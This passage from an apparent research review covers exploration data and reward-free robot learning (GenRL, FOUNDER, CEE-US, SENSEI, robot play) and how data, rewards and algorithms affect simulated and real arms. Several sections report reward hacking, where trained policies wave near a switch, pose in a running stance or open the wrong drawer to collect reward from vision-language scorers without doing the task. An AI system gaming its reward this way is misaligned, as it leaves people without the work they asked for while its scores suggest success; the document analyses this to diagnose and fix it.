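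Data therefore still affects scores on these locomotion tasks more than the algorithm does. Sparse-TD-JEPA scores 714, 10 percent more than the 648 that FB, a method from 2021, reaches on the same kind of data. Replacing DIAYN's walker data with RND's nearly doubles FB's score. For the arm, camera images and small datasets, however, the algorithm mattered as much as the data or more, and the humanoid needed both better data and a better algorithm. Yarats and colleagues claimed only that data collection matters as much as algorithms, which fits the later evidence better than their paper's title does.

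Some researchers now use the learning agent to improve data collection. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent trains FB while it explores, and it keeps choosing the behaviours that are rarest in the data it has collected so far.

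## GenRL: new tasks succeed for a simulated walker and fail for a kitchen robot

In the ExORL experiments, a program computed the reward for every task from the simulator's exact state. *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) lets the user describe the task instead, with a sentence or a short video. Its agents see only camera images. They train offline on recordings without rewards or descriptions, then try to learn the task the user describes. The researchers tested the method on four simulated bodies that only had to move themselves, and on a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The four bodies managed many tasks for which nobody had collected data. The arm managed the kitchen tasks in its data, some of them unreliably, and generally failed at useful new ones.

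### From a prompt to a policy

GenRL connects two models. The first, InternVideo2, is an existing video-language model that turns eight frames of video, or a sentence, into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Clips and sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The second is a world model of one body or kitchen, trained on the agent's recordings. It compresses each camera image into a state, predicts the next state from the current one and an action, and can decode a state back into an image.

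Two smaller networks translate between them. The connector takes the embedding of a clip and predicts the corresponding sequence of world-model states. Any eight consecutive frames in the recordings have both an embedding and a sequence of states, so training the connector requires no extra data. But the user's prompt is usually text, and the embedding of a sentence differs from the embedding of a video that shows the same thing. The aligner, which is trained to remove random noise from video embeddings, corrects for this. It processes a sentence's embedding as if it were a noisy video embedding, so the recordings don't need written descriptions.

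Suppose the user types "spider running fast", the prompt for making the four-legged quadruped run. The video-language model turns the words into an embedding, the aligner moves it towards the video embeddings, and the connector produces eight target states. A policy then trains in imagination, which means that it acts in sequences predicted by the world model and never in the simulator. Its reward for a step is

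r = cos(g(s), g(s*))

Here, s is the state the world model predicts after the action, s* is the target state for that step, and g is the first layer of the image decoder. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A body lying on the ground can't immediately match the first frame of a running motion, so GenRL slides the target along the imagined sequence to find where it fits best, then compares frame by frame from there.

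Training the world model and its translators takes about five days for each body, and training a policy for a new prompt takes less than five hours. The policy can learn without reusing the recordings, with only a slight loss in performance. Mazzaglia and colleagues call this "data-free policy learning", but only this last stage is data-free, since the world model is trained on the recordings.

Without the aligner, which translates the prompt, GenRL's average score over all tasks fell from 0.76 to 0.17. A random agent scores 0 on this scale, and an agent trained specially for the task scores 1. The recordings and the world model were the same in both cases, so a very low score can come entirely from a badly translated prompt.

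The wording of the prompt also matters. Mazzaglia and colleagues tuned their prompts by hand and ended up using "praying" for sitting on the knees. Later vision-language models are still sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) investigates how rewording a task changes the reward for the same robot trajectory.

### Similar amounts of exploration

The walker and the kitchen arm had similar amounts of exploration data, and the arm had more data overall.

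| Recorded observations | Walker | Kitchen arm |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration data | 1.0 million | 0.8 million |
| Task-specific data | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| Tasks in the task-specific data | Stand, walk, run | Open the microwave, slide a cabinet open, turn on a burner, switch on a light |
| Total | 2.5 million | 3.6 million |

Each walker task has 500,000 observations and each kitchen task has 700,000. The kitchen arm still did not do nearly as well as the walker on new tasks, so the quantity of exploration alone does not determine how well an agent handles them.

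The exploration data came from Plan2Explore, a method based on rewarding disagreement between predictors (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020, *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*). Earlier curious agents computed a state's novelty only after reaching it, so they tended to return to places that were no longer new. Plan2Explore trains its exploring policy on imagined sequences of actions inside a world model, so the policy can head for disagreement several steps away. The agent then runs the policy in the simulator, adds the result to its data and retrains the models.

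Sekar and colleagues let the agent explore for up to a million steps without any task, then trained policies for specific tasks in imagination. Across 20 control tasks, such as standing, walking, running and flipping, these policies performed nearly as well as those of Dreamer, an agent that received the task's reward throughout. This was good evidence that exploration data helps, but most of the tasks involved moving the agent's own body. A kitchen with many separate objects was a harder test of the same exploration method.

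### New poses for the walker, a closed door for the arm

On tasks in its data, the kitchen arm succeeded in 97 percent of attempts at the microwave and all attempts at the sliding cabinet, but only 62 percent at the burner and 46 percent at the light. Mazzaglia and colleagues trace some of these failures to the connector, which tends to produce slightly moving targets even when the prompt describes something static. So the arm was already unreliable on some tasks for which it had hundreds of thousands of relevant observations.

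The new tasks were ones not deliberately included in the data. The walker had to do backflips, stand on one foot, kick high, lie down, kneel and hold a lunge. The stickman, a walker with arms and a head, also had to box and do a headstand. The paper reports scores for the new tasks only in charts, so the last column below gives approximate figures calculated from its tabulated averages over all tasks.

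| Body | Average on tasks in the data | Average on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.93 (3 tasks) | 0.66 (6 tasks) |
| Stickman | 0.63 (3 tasks) | 0.67 (9 tasks) |
| Quadruped | 0.92 (3 tasks) | 0.90 (3 tasks) |
| Cheetah | 0.74 (1 task) | 1.0 (2 tasks) |
| Kitchen arm | 0.76 (4 tasks) | No score |

These tasks are new in that no agent practised them to produce the data, but the recordings may well contain the movements. A walker that seeks out unfamiliar poses for a million steps will kneel, topple over and stand on one leg many times, even if nobody labels those moments. The results therefore don't conflict with the two-worlds argument, which concerns actions missing from the data. They show that a prompt can pick out and assemble behaviour from unlabelled exploration. Learners that stay close to recorded actions did worse on the new tasks, as they had in ExORL.

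Mazzaglia and colleagues then retrained the walker's world model on different parts of its dataset and tested each version on all the walker's tasks. The full dataset gave the best results, followed by exploration data alone. Among the task-specific parts, the running data were more useful across tasks than the walking or standing data. The standing data transferred poorly, as in ExORL, but were enough for lying down and kneeling.

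The comparison somewhat favours exploration data, because the exploration part holds twice as many observations as any of the three task-specific parts. The full dataset is larger still, which may partly explain why it came first. But the three task-specific parts are equal in size, so the gap between running and standing data must come from their contents.

In the kitchen, the arm could follow new prompts such as "reach the microwave", and the decoded targets for "moving to the left" and even "swan pose" looked sensible. When the researchers asked it to open the double-door cabinet at the top left, the arm might reach for the cabinet but did not open it. They say the arm "probably never opened that cabinet in the training dataset", so no offline method could reproduce the behaviour. They do not report how many door openings the 3.6 million observations contain.

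The explanation is plausible, because a curiosity-driven robot arm can keep finding new poses without touching anything, a problem the CEE-US experiments addressed directly. But it is inferred from a failure that GenRL's reward could also have caused.

### What counts as expert data

Mazzaglia and colleagues conclude more broadly from their experience that an agent needs some expert data or demonstrations to solve more complex tasks. They describe their own task-specific data as coming from an expert reinforcement learning agent, but elsewhere in the paper they specify that it is the replay buffer, or stored experience, of DreamerV3 agents while they were learning each task with a reward.

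A replay buffer differs from a set of demonstrations because it records the whole learning process. An agent learning to open a microwave first waves its arm about, may brush against the door, then opens it once by accident, and only later opens it reliably. If the agent learned the task, the buffer contains many door openings alongside many failed attempts. GenRL's kitchen scores therefore fit the weaker claim that the data had to include the key transition often enough for the world model to learn it, but they don't show that the data had to come from an expert.

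The ablation doesn't settle this either, because it covers only the walker. It doesn't show how the four familiar kitchen tasks would have gone with exploration data alone, or with the early, clumsy part of each replay buffer. For the walker, adding task-specific data to exploration data helped, which is some support for a mixture.

An older experiment in the same simulated kitchen also counts against the strong version of the claim. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called LEXA without demonstrations or task rewards. LEXA spent half of its episodes exploring by disagreement, much as Plan2Explore does. In the other half, it practised returning to situations shown in images it had already recorded. After training, it could match a goal image by moving up to three objects, from a set that included the kettle, the light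 switch and a cabinet.

LEXA's practice at reaching goals is probably an important part of this. If a curious agent happens to move a kettle once, its data contains one example. LEXA could choose the image of the moved kettle as a goal and try to reproduce it, which adds more examples. GenRL's exploration data had no such practice stage. Mendonca and colleagues therefore show that an agent can find key transitions in this kitchen without an expert, but not that curiosity alone would record them often enough for offline training.

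A reward-driven learner needs no teacher, but someone must name the task in advance, write a reward for it and let the agent practise in the environment. This is impossible for a task that no one had thought of when the data were collected.

### The same recordings with a different reward

*FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) partly tested whether GenRL's failures came from its data. It reused GenRL's recordings for the cheetah, walker, stickman and kitchen, and the same video-language model, but changed how the agent interprets the prompt and what it gets rewarded for. If a task that failed under GenRL succeeded with these changes, lack of data could not have caused the failure.

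GenRL translates a prompt into eight successive states, each describing a single image, while FOUNDER translates it into one goal state. That state also includes the world model's memory of the preceding steps, which can hold information that a still image lacks, such as speed. A network then predicts how many steps the policy has left to reach the goal, which Wang and colleagues call the temporal distance. The policy earns more reward the smaller this number is.

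The network learns from the recordings to predict the temporal distance between two states. For two states ten steps apart in a 50-step sequence, the training target is 10/50, or 0.2. For two states from different trajectories, it is the maximum, 1. The reward is the negative of the predicted distance, so an agent far from its goal gets nearly −1 and an agent at its goal gets 0.

| Task | Has its own data | GenRL, original | GenRL, rerun by Wang and colleagues | FOUNDER |
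|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: microwave | Yes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kitchen: sliding cabinet | Yes | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Kitchen: burner | Yes | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Kitchen: light | Yes | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen: kettle | No | Not tested | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Cheetah: flip | No | Not tested | −0.04 | 0.97 |

On the cheetah's flip, GenRL scored slightly worse than random movement, while FOUNDER nearly matched an agent trained specially to flip. The cheetah's recordings came from exploration and from an agent learning to run, and none were collected for flipping. They still held enough to learn the flip, and GenRL failed because of how it specified and rewarded the task. Anyone who saw only GenRL's score might have concluded that the data lacked the movement, as the GenRL paper did about the cabinet door.

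Neither change alone fixed the flip. When Wang and colleagues used temporal distance in GenRL and changed nothing else, the flip scored 0.06. When they used FOUNDER's goal states but kept a cosine reward, it scored −0.26. Temporal distance alone also worsened performance on some tasks that GenRL had handled well, including the walker's walking task, where the score fell from 0.95 to 0.42.

The light switch task supports the same conclusion. Its 700,000 observations come from an agent learning to turn on that switch, yet GenRL never succeeded in the rerun, while FOUNDER succeeded in 97 percent of attempts.

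The kettle result is harder to interpret. The kettle task has no data of its own, and both methods succeeded about a third of the time. This would make sense if the arm had moved the kettle only occasionally while exploring or working on another task, so that the world model predicts its movement poorly. But a middling score is weak evidence for this explanation, because FOUNDER also scored only 0.60 on the burner, which has plenty of data, and its variant with a cosine reward scored 1.00 on the same recordings.

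The best score any method reaches on a dataset is a lower limit on what the dataset allows. For the burner that limit is 1.00, so the data can't explain the scores of 0.35 and 0.60. For the stickman's flip, FOUNDER scored 0.41, while an older approach that compares the agent's video embeddings directly with the prompt reached 0.62. For the kettle, none of the five methods in the main comparison scored above 0.35, and two conventional learners that Wang and colleagues tried separately hardly ever moved it. The data remain the most likely cause of the low kettle scores, but another method may do better.

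Kitchen results also vary a great deal. For the light, Mazzaglia and colleagues report an average of 0.46 with a standard error of 0.09 over ten random seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.28 across trained arms. The rerun with six seeds then gave zero. For the kettle, Wang and colleagues report GenRL's score as 0.35 ± 0.48 and call the second number a standard deviation across seeds. But it probably measures the spread between attempts, because scoring every attempt as 0 or 1 would give almost the same number: √(0.35 × 0.65) is 0.477. We therefore can't tell whether every trained arm moved the kettle about a third of the time, or two of the six always moved it and the others never did. Differences of 0.2 or 0.3 between kitchen scores are weak evidence. The cheetah's improvement is more reliable, because its score rose by a full point with spreads of 0.01 and 0.02.

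### Imitating how a task looks

Wang and colleagues found that a GenRL arm that was supposed to turn on the light sometimes just waved near the switch. An agent trained with FOUNDER's goal states and a cosine reward ran on the spot or crept forward very slowly in a running pose. It had moved properly early in training, but later its real performance fell while its reward kept rising. This is called reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing the task.

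Mendonca and colleagues had explained the mechanism in 2021. A similarity score compares the whole scene, including the robot's own body. The robot can easily move its body into the right position, which earns most of the reward. Moving the object is harder and earns little more. An invented example shows how uneven the reward can be. Three numbers describe a scene, one each for the arm being at rest, the arm being at the cabinet handle and the door being open. The goal is (0, 3, 1), since the arm fills more of the picture than the door. The arm needs 10 steps to reach the handle and 30 more to open the door.

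| Scene | Numbers | Cosine reward | Steps to goal | Temporal-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at rest, door shut | (3, 0, 0) | 0.00 | 40 | −0.8 |
| Arm at handle, door shut | (0, 3, 0) | 0.95 | 30 | −0.6 |
| Arm at rest, door open | (3, 0, 1) | 0.10 | 10 | −0.2 |
| Arm at handle, door open | (0, 3, 1) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0 |

With the cosine reward, an arm that reaches for the handle and stops there already earns 95 percent of the maximum reward per step. Opening the door adds 0.05, and a clumsy attempt that moves the arm out of position reduces the reward by more than that. With temporal distance, reaching the handle covers only a quarter of the distance to the goal, and the remaining reward depends on opening the door.

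GenRL's arm reached for the cabinet door but did not open it. We would expect this from an arm with no data about opening doors, but also from one that has such data and is rewarded for movements that look right.

The reward may also explain some of the difference between the walker and the arm. A picture of a walker contains nothing to match except the walker, so a similarity reward works well. Mendonca and colleagues found that cosine rewards did better than temporal distance on body poses for both the walker and the quadruped. GenRL's reward therefore suited lunges and headstands but not kitchen tasks, regardless of the data. The experiments do not show whether the walker did better because of better data coverage, a better-fitting reward or both.

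Temporal distance also depends on the recordings. If no trajectory shows the door moving from shut to open, the network is never trained on those two states in one sequence, so its distance estimates can't separate a promising pull from a useless one. If no image shows an open door, the prompt can't be translated into a proper goal state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the data limit how well FOUNDER can perform.

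Rewards from vision-language models still have such faults in 2026, although the models are much stronger. *RoboReward* (2026) documents errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robots. The model misjudged an attempt in which a drawer stayed closed and gave only 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot pulled the drawer open. It also gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy for a nut-assembly task collected more and more reward from a vision-language model without completing the task.

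A faulty reward can also make a robot succeed more often while making a particular failure more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a model that judges success from eight camera frames and the instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. The Robometer-trained policies behaved the same way on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent of 120 trials.

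These policies kept interacting with the simulator during training, so missing data can't explain the result. Luo and colleagues attribute it to the arm's behavior before training, when most of its failures achieved very little and got low scores from Robometer. Robometer scored wrong-drawer openings much higher because they look like progress, so training replaced the low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings. The usual check on a reward model, which compares a randomly chosen success with a randomly chosen failure, didn't reveal this problem because the success scored higher 85 percent of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer opening, the success scored higher only 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

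One fix was to re-render each attempt's images before scoring them, with every object that the instruction does not name put back in its original place, so that moving the wrong drawer did not raise the score. Successes rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 1.9 points. The method requires a way to redraw the scene, and it addresses attempts that move the wrong object, not those in which the arm only poses beside the right one.

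### Is the behaviour missing, or has the agent failed to find it?

The most direct way to find out is to search the recordings. Mendonca and colleagues did something similar when they counted how often LEXA happened to achieve its test goals while exploring. Farama Foundation's *Franka Kitchen*, the documentation for a version of the simulator, already provides a criterion for the cabinet. It lists opening the left hinged cabinet as a standard task, with a goal angle of 1.45 radians, or about 83 degrees. The kitchen recordings are public, available as an 11.2-gigabyte download in *genrl_datasets* by the user mazpie. They consist of images and actions, so someone would have to train a program to recognise the open door in the frames, or look through a sample by eye.

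Such a count should also include small movements. If the door opens ten degrees and falls shut again, the goal has not been met, but the data contains the key transition, from which a world model could learn that pulling works. If the door never moves in any of the 3.6 million observations, the diagnosis by Mazzaglia and colleagues is right, and better rewards won't help unless the model can apply what it learned from the microwave door. If the door moves hundreds of times, the prompt and the reward become more likely causes of the failure.

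When the recordings contain the behaviour, training on them with the true reward separates the remaining causes. If an arm learns to open the door when rewarded for the hinge angle but fails when rewarded for matching a prompt, the problem is how the task was specified. If it fails with both rewards, the recordings may have too few examples, or the learning method may be unable to use them. The comparison between GenRL and FOUNDER is a weaker form of this test because it replaces one imperfect reward with another. A success with the second reward is informative, as with the cheetah's flip, but a second failure, as with the kettle, doesn't identify the cause.

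Engineers could also test the diagnosis by adding a few dozen trajectories of the door opening to the kitchen dataset and retraining the world model, while keeping the prompt and the reward the same. If the arm then opened the cabinet, the missing trajectories would have been the obstacle. If it still stopped at the handle, more exploration would not have helped. Wang and colleagues did not include the hinged cabinet among their five kitchen tasks, so its failure is probable but untested.

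## CEE-US: a curious robot arm that learns to handle blocks

A curious walker gathers useful data almost automatically, because every command to its motors moves the body it must learn to control. But a robot arm can move a block only after reaching it, gripping it and applying force in the right direction. Until then, the recordings show only that the block stays still.

Suppose that lifting a block takes three steps: reaching it, closing the fingers around it, and raising it without letting go. If an arm moving at random has a one-in-ten chance of completing each step, it lifts the block about once in 1,000 attempts. With one attempt per episode of 100 steps, a dataset of 600,000 steps would contain about six lifts. As with the child-proof latch, an explorer that builds on the steps it has already managed would need far fewer attempts. But it would have to keep returning to the block, and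 seeking novelty often doesn't lead it to do so.

The arm can reach many unfamiliar states just by moving through empty space. Dividing each of the gripper's three coordinates and three velocities into ten ranges gives a million combinations that the arm can visit without touching anything. An intrinsic reward for unfamiliar states encourages the arm to visit all of them, which is why ExORL's Jaco arm spent its time outside the workspace.

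Despite the preceding results and the GenRL arm's failure at the cabinet, there is evidence that exploration can work for manipulation as well as locomotion. The main evidence comes from *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022). Its agent, CEE-US, starts with no demonstrations and no task, and is lifting blocks within an hour of simulated play.

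### The same networks for every block

In CEE-US, a simulated arm with seven joints handles four blocks on a large flat surface. Each action moves the gripper in three dimensions and opens or closes it. For every block, the agent receives 12 exact numbers that give its position, orientation and velocities.

The world model is a graph network with one node per block. It predicts the next step with two small networks:

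eᵢⱼ = g_edge(sᵢ, sⱼ, c)

change in sᵢ = g_node(sᵢ, c, average of eᵢⱼ over the other blocks j)

Here sᵢ is the state of block i, and c contains the robot's state and action. The edge network computes how two blocks affect each other, and the node network combines these effects to predict how block i will move. A third network predicts the robot's next state.

An ordinary neural network receives all these numbers in one long list and must learn separately how each block responds to a push. The graph network applies the same node network to every block, so a push on one block provides training for all four. It also works with more or fewer blocks than it trained on.

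CEE-US trains five graph networks and rewards actions on which their predictions disagree. The networks' object structure changes where they disagree, as Sancaktar and colleagues showed in Playground, a simpler environment in which a sliding ball pushes four objects around a walled area. After 25 rounds of training, the graph networks disagreed mainly about what would happen near the objects. Ordinary networks needed more than 100 rounds to produce useful disagreement there. Early on, their training data included few collisions, and all of them predicted that the ball would pass straight through the objects. Because they agreed on this wrong prediction, moving the ball toward an object earned little reward.

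The second ingredient is planning. At every step, CEE-US samples 128 sequences of 30 actions and uses the world model to predict where each would lead. It keeps the ten sequences with the most total disagreement, samples new ones around them, and refines the plan over three rounds in all. The arm carries out only the first action, then CEE-US plans again. A sequence can therefore be chosen for a collision predicted 20 steps ahead, even if the arm only makes ordinary movements through the air until then.

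Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) had already combined planning towards novelty with relabelling and offline training in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, but they tested the combination on a walker and three other simple simulated bodies.

### From first contact to throwing

The robot plays in iterations of 2,000 steps. After each iteration, the five networks train again on all the data collected so far. Forty-five iterations correspond to an hour of real time.

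| Behaviour | Iterations | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly moves a block | 8 | 11 minutes |
| Lifts blocks | About 30 | 40 minutes |
| Often throws, flips and moves several blocks | 50 | 67 minutes |
| End of play | 300 | About 6.5 hours |

With three standard curiosity methods, ICM, RND and the original disagreement method, the arm rarely touched the blocks even after 300 iterations. These methods train a policy to explore instead of planning at each step. A version of CEE-US with ordinary networks in place of graph networks learned to handle the blocks, but much more slowly than the full version.

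Planning alone accounts for part of the gain. Sancaktar and colleagues confirmed this by giving the planner RND's intrinsic reward for unfamiliar states. Even with ordinary networks, the arm interacted with blocks far more than it did under the usual RND policy. With graph networks and RND's reward, it kept blocks in the air for longer than CEE-US did, but it was slower to learn to pick and place them and ended up worse at flipping and throwing. RND keeps rewarding every new position in the air. In CEE-US, once the graph networks can predict lifting for one block, they can predict it for all of them, so the disagreement reward steers the arm to something else.

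The standard methods ran with their published settings for 600,000 steps, so the results show that CEE-US is far more efficient, but not that the other methods would never discover the blocks.

### Offline training on the recorded play

Sancaktar and colleagues then used the recordings as offline datasets, with 500,000 steps from each method in Playground and 600,000 in the block environment. They relabelled the data with task rewards and trained policies with CQL, one of the cautious learners in ExORL. The table gives the policies' success rates.

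| Task | RND data | ICM data | Planner with ordinary networks | CEE-US data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground: move the ball to a target | 0.35 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Playground: move one object to a target | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Arm: reach a target | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Arm: pick and place one block | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

The learner and the amount of data are the same across each row, so the differences come from what the recordings contain. CEE-US's data are much better for moving objects than those from the same planner without object structure. The two curiosity methods' data also gave poor results for reaching, which involves no object, so their low pick-and-place scores reflect generally poor coverage as well as a lack of contact with blocks.

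The score of 0.43 is less impressive than it looks, because half of the pick-and-place targets were on the ground and a policy that could only push blocks might reach 0.50. The offline policy may have lifted blocks, but its average score does not establish this. Sancaktar and colleagues also kept the best policy from each training run, because CQL tended to get worse with further training. CQL learned nothing useful about moving blocks until its input included each block's position relative to the gripper, which the world model did not need.

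The offline learner, CQL, could not learn tasks with several blocks from this amount of data. A different learner might have done better, since ExORL had found that plain TD3 usually beats CQL on exploration data.

### Using the world model directly

The same play gave much better results when the researchers kept the world model and planned with it. They replaced the disagreement reward with a reward for the task and trained nothing further. The robot had always played with four blocks, but the tests used two to six.

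| Task | 2 blocks | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 6 blocks | Ordinary networks, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Flip | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Throw to a target | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.32 |
| Stack in one tower | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.02 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.00 |

A stacking attempt counts as a success only if the whole tower stands. The other scores are the share of blocks that reached their goals, and most pick-and-place goals were on the ground. With two blocks, a quarter of the goals were in the air, so pushing alone could have scored at most 0.75. The planner scored 0.94, so it must have lifted some blocks.

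The arm usually stacked two blocks but almost never four. Something besides height also caused failures, because the arm built two separate two-block towers in only 24 percent of attempts. If each tower had stood 91 percent of the time, independently of the other, both would have stood 83 percent of the time. Sancaktar and colleagues name the planner's 30-step horizon as a limit on long tasks, and blocks getting in each other's way probably also contribute. More exploration data might not have helped much.

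Sancaktar and colleagues also tried CEE-US on Robodesk, a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding cabinet, buttons and loose objects. After play without a task, the planner opened the drawer in 97 percent of attempts and the cabinet in 87 percent. It pressed a green button in 87 percent and pushed a flat block off the desk in 58 percent. They call these results preliminary, but the results matter for the GenRL kitchen because they show that an arm can learn to open furniture from curiosity, with no expert and no practice at the task.

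The conditions were favourable, though. The agent always knew exactly where every object was, whereas GenRL's agents saw only camera images. Everything happened in simulation, with few objects. The simulator started a new episode every 100 steps, which meant 6,000 resets during play. On a real table, a person or a machine would have to do each reset. Someone also had to write a reward for every test task, and the stacking reward included a small bonus for moving the gripper towards the next block.

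### When the policy fails but the data are good enough

Agents can also learn from exploration data without hand-written rewards. In *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, Bagatella and Martius (2023) trained agents to reach any given state, using only 200,000 steps (about two hours) of curious exploration per environment. For each recorded step, they picked a goal from later in the same trajectory or from elsewhere in the data. A step earned a reward of 1 if it reached its goal and 0 otherwise. The environments included a robot kitchen and an arm that pushes a block.

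The policies from all four main learning methods failed at block pushing. Bagatella and Martius then discarded the policies but kept the value estimates used to train them, and used a planner to search for actions leading to states of high value. Success rose more on pushing than in any other environment. The recordings therefore contained useful information about pushing that the policies did not use.

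One cause is a false peak in the value estimates. With a discount of 0.9, states three, two and one steps from the goal should have values of 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90. Suppose an error raises the first value to 0.85. A policy that compares only neighbouring states then stays where it is, because the next state on the way to the goal has a value of 0.81. A planner that looks two steps ahead finds the state valued at 0.90 and continues towards the goal. Bagatella and Martius prove that correct values for reaching a goal never have such peaks, so every such peak is a learning error.

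Their planner looked 15 steps ahead, which let it escape small peaks but not large ones. For long tasks, such as crossing a maze, they also had to estimate long distances by chaining together estimates of short ones, which tend to be more accurate. False peaks probably don't fully explain the failures at pushing, because they were not clearly more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

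### Curiosity from camera images

CEE-US receives a list of objects, which in effect identifies what is worth investigating. An agent that sees only pixels has no such list. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a chicken-or-egg problem, because the agent can't know that something is interesting until it has tried it. It solves this by taking its idea of what is interesting from a vision-language model trained on pictures and text made by people.

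SENSEI begins with images that Plan2Explore, the explorer behind GenRL's data, has collected. It shows them in pairs to GPT-4, asks which is more interesting, and trains a small network to predict the answers. On the desk, the predicted score rises when the arm opens the drawer or pushes a block. The agent then explores with a reward that combines this score with disagreement:

r = interest + β × disagreement

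The weight β is small when the agent's situation is dull and larger when it is interesting, so the agent goes to the drawer first and then tries unfamiliar actions there. Seeking interesting situations and trying unfamiliar actions are both necessary. In a simulated dungeon, an agent rewarded only for interest carried a key to a locked chest and then stayed beside it, because standing there already scored highly and opening the chest ended the episode.

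On Robodesk, Sancaktar and colleagues compared a million steps of exploration by each method. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm. RND moved it around in the middle of the picture, where it often hit the buttons. SENSEI touched most of the objects more often than either. SENSEI therefore explored better, but this doesn't yet show that it would manipulate objects better, because they tested later task learning only in the dungeon, where the agent could continue to interact. SENSEI also depends partly on its first round of images and tends to reinforce whatever behaviour they contain.

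Plan2Explore and CEE-US both reward disagreement between predictors, but at the same simulated desk, Plan2Explore mostly stretched its arm while CEE-US learned to open the drawer. They differ in what they observe, how their world models represent objects and how they choose actions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the result. It does show that curiosity can be useful for manipulation. The failures of exploration in manipulation are specific to particular explorers, above all those that reward novelty in camera images or in the arm's own position.

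Any explorer has to overcome the multiplication of small probabilities, and the successful ones have had help. CEE-US gets a list of objects, and SENSEI gets a human sense of what matters. For robot hands, *ContactExplorer* (2026) counts which fingers have touched which parts of an object's surface and rewards rare combinations, so waving the hand in empty space earns no reward. However, the counts depend on the object's current and goal positions, so the exploration serves a given task.

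### Starting with a ready-made grasp

Much of the recent work removes the hard steps from the chain. In *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025), the robot can already pick up an object and put it down somewhere else. Given a view of the table, GPT-4o proposes an arrangement that the robot has not yet produced and a series of moves to reach it. A second step checks whether the plan is physically plausible, and a memory of earlier arrangements helps avoid repeats. Without that memory, the robot discovered 22 percent fewer distinct arrangements.

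Lee and colleagues trained policies by behaviour cloning on the resulting data and asked them to reproduce arrangements shown in goal images. In a simulation with five objects, these policies succeeded in 58 percent of attempts, compared with 50 percent for policies trained on human-collected data, and 8 percent and 0 percent for those trained on data from two curiosity methods. The lead over human-collected data may be due to chance. Every figure is a multiple of one twelfth, so each policy may have had as few as 12 attempts, in which case the difference is a single success. The lead over the curiosity methods is too large to explain by chance.

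Behaviour cloning failed on ExORL's exploration data but works here because each recorded action is a competent pick-and-place move, and the policy can use the goal image to choose which move to make. In this respect, the recordings are more like play data, which show skilled handling of objects without a set task, than like data from an agent that starts with no skills.

In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a robot also invents its own exercises. Language models write programs for the robot, try them out and save the successful ones as reusable skills. To choose an exercise, the system multiplies a novelty score by 4r(1 − r), where r is the robot's average success rate so far at the skills involved. This factor is 1 when r is 0.5 and 0.36 when r is 0.1 or 0.9, so the system favours skills that the robot can perform some of the time.

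After play, the system succeeded at 43.8 percent of tasks in one simulated benchmark, compared with 23.2 percent for a simpler programming agent that had not played. Part of that difference comes from the system's more elaborate planning and retrying. When Zhang and colleagues gave only the saved skills to the simpler agent, its success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points in a different simulator and by 8.8 on real robots. On a second benchmark, play raised success at closing things from 36 to 73 percent, but at opening them only from 14 to 20 percent. A push is often enough to close a drawer, while opening one usually takes a grip and a pull.

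### Play on real arms

Real arms need a way to reset the scene, stay safe and tell whether an attempt worked. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that autonomous collection scales only when the resets and the labelling of outcomes are reliable. Grasping meets both conditions. In QT-Opt, an earlier project, seven arms collected more than 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot-hours, but they were practising a single known task. Supervision becomes harder when robots choose among many tasks. In one system the survey describes, an automatic filter caught only 17 of 31 unsafe proposals, so people still had to watch the robots.

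By 2026, robot arms could play for hours with little help. In *Tether* (2026), an arm practised six tasks over about 26 hours and produced more than 1,000 trajectories. People had to step in five times, mostly because a bowl had fallen from a shelf and landed upside down, and a single arm could rarely turn it upright. Policies trained on the accumulating data kept improving.

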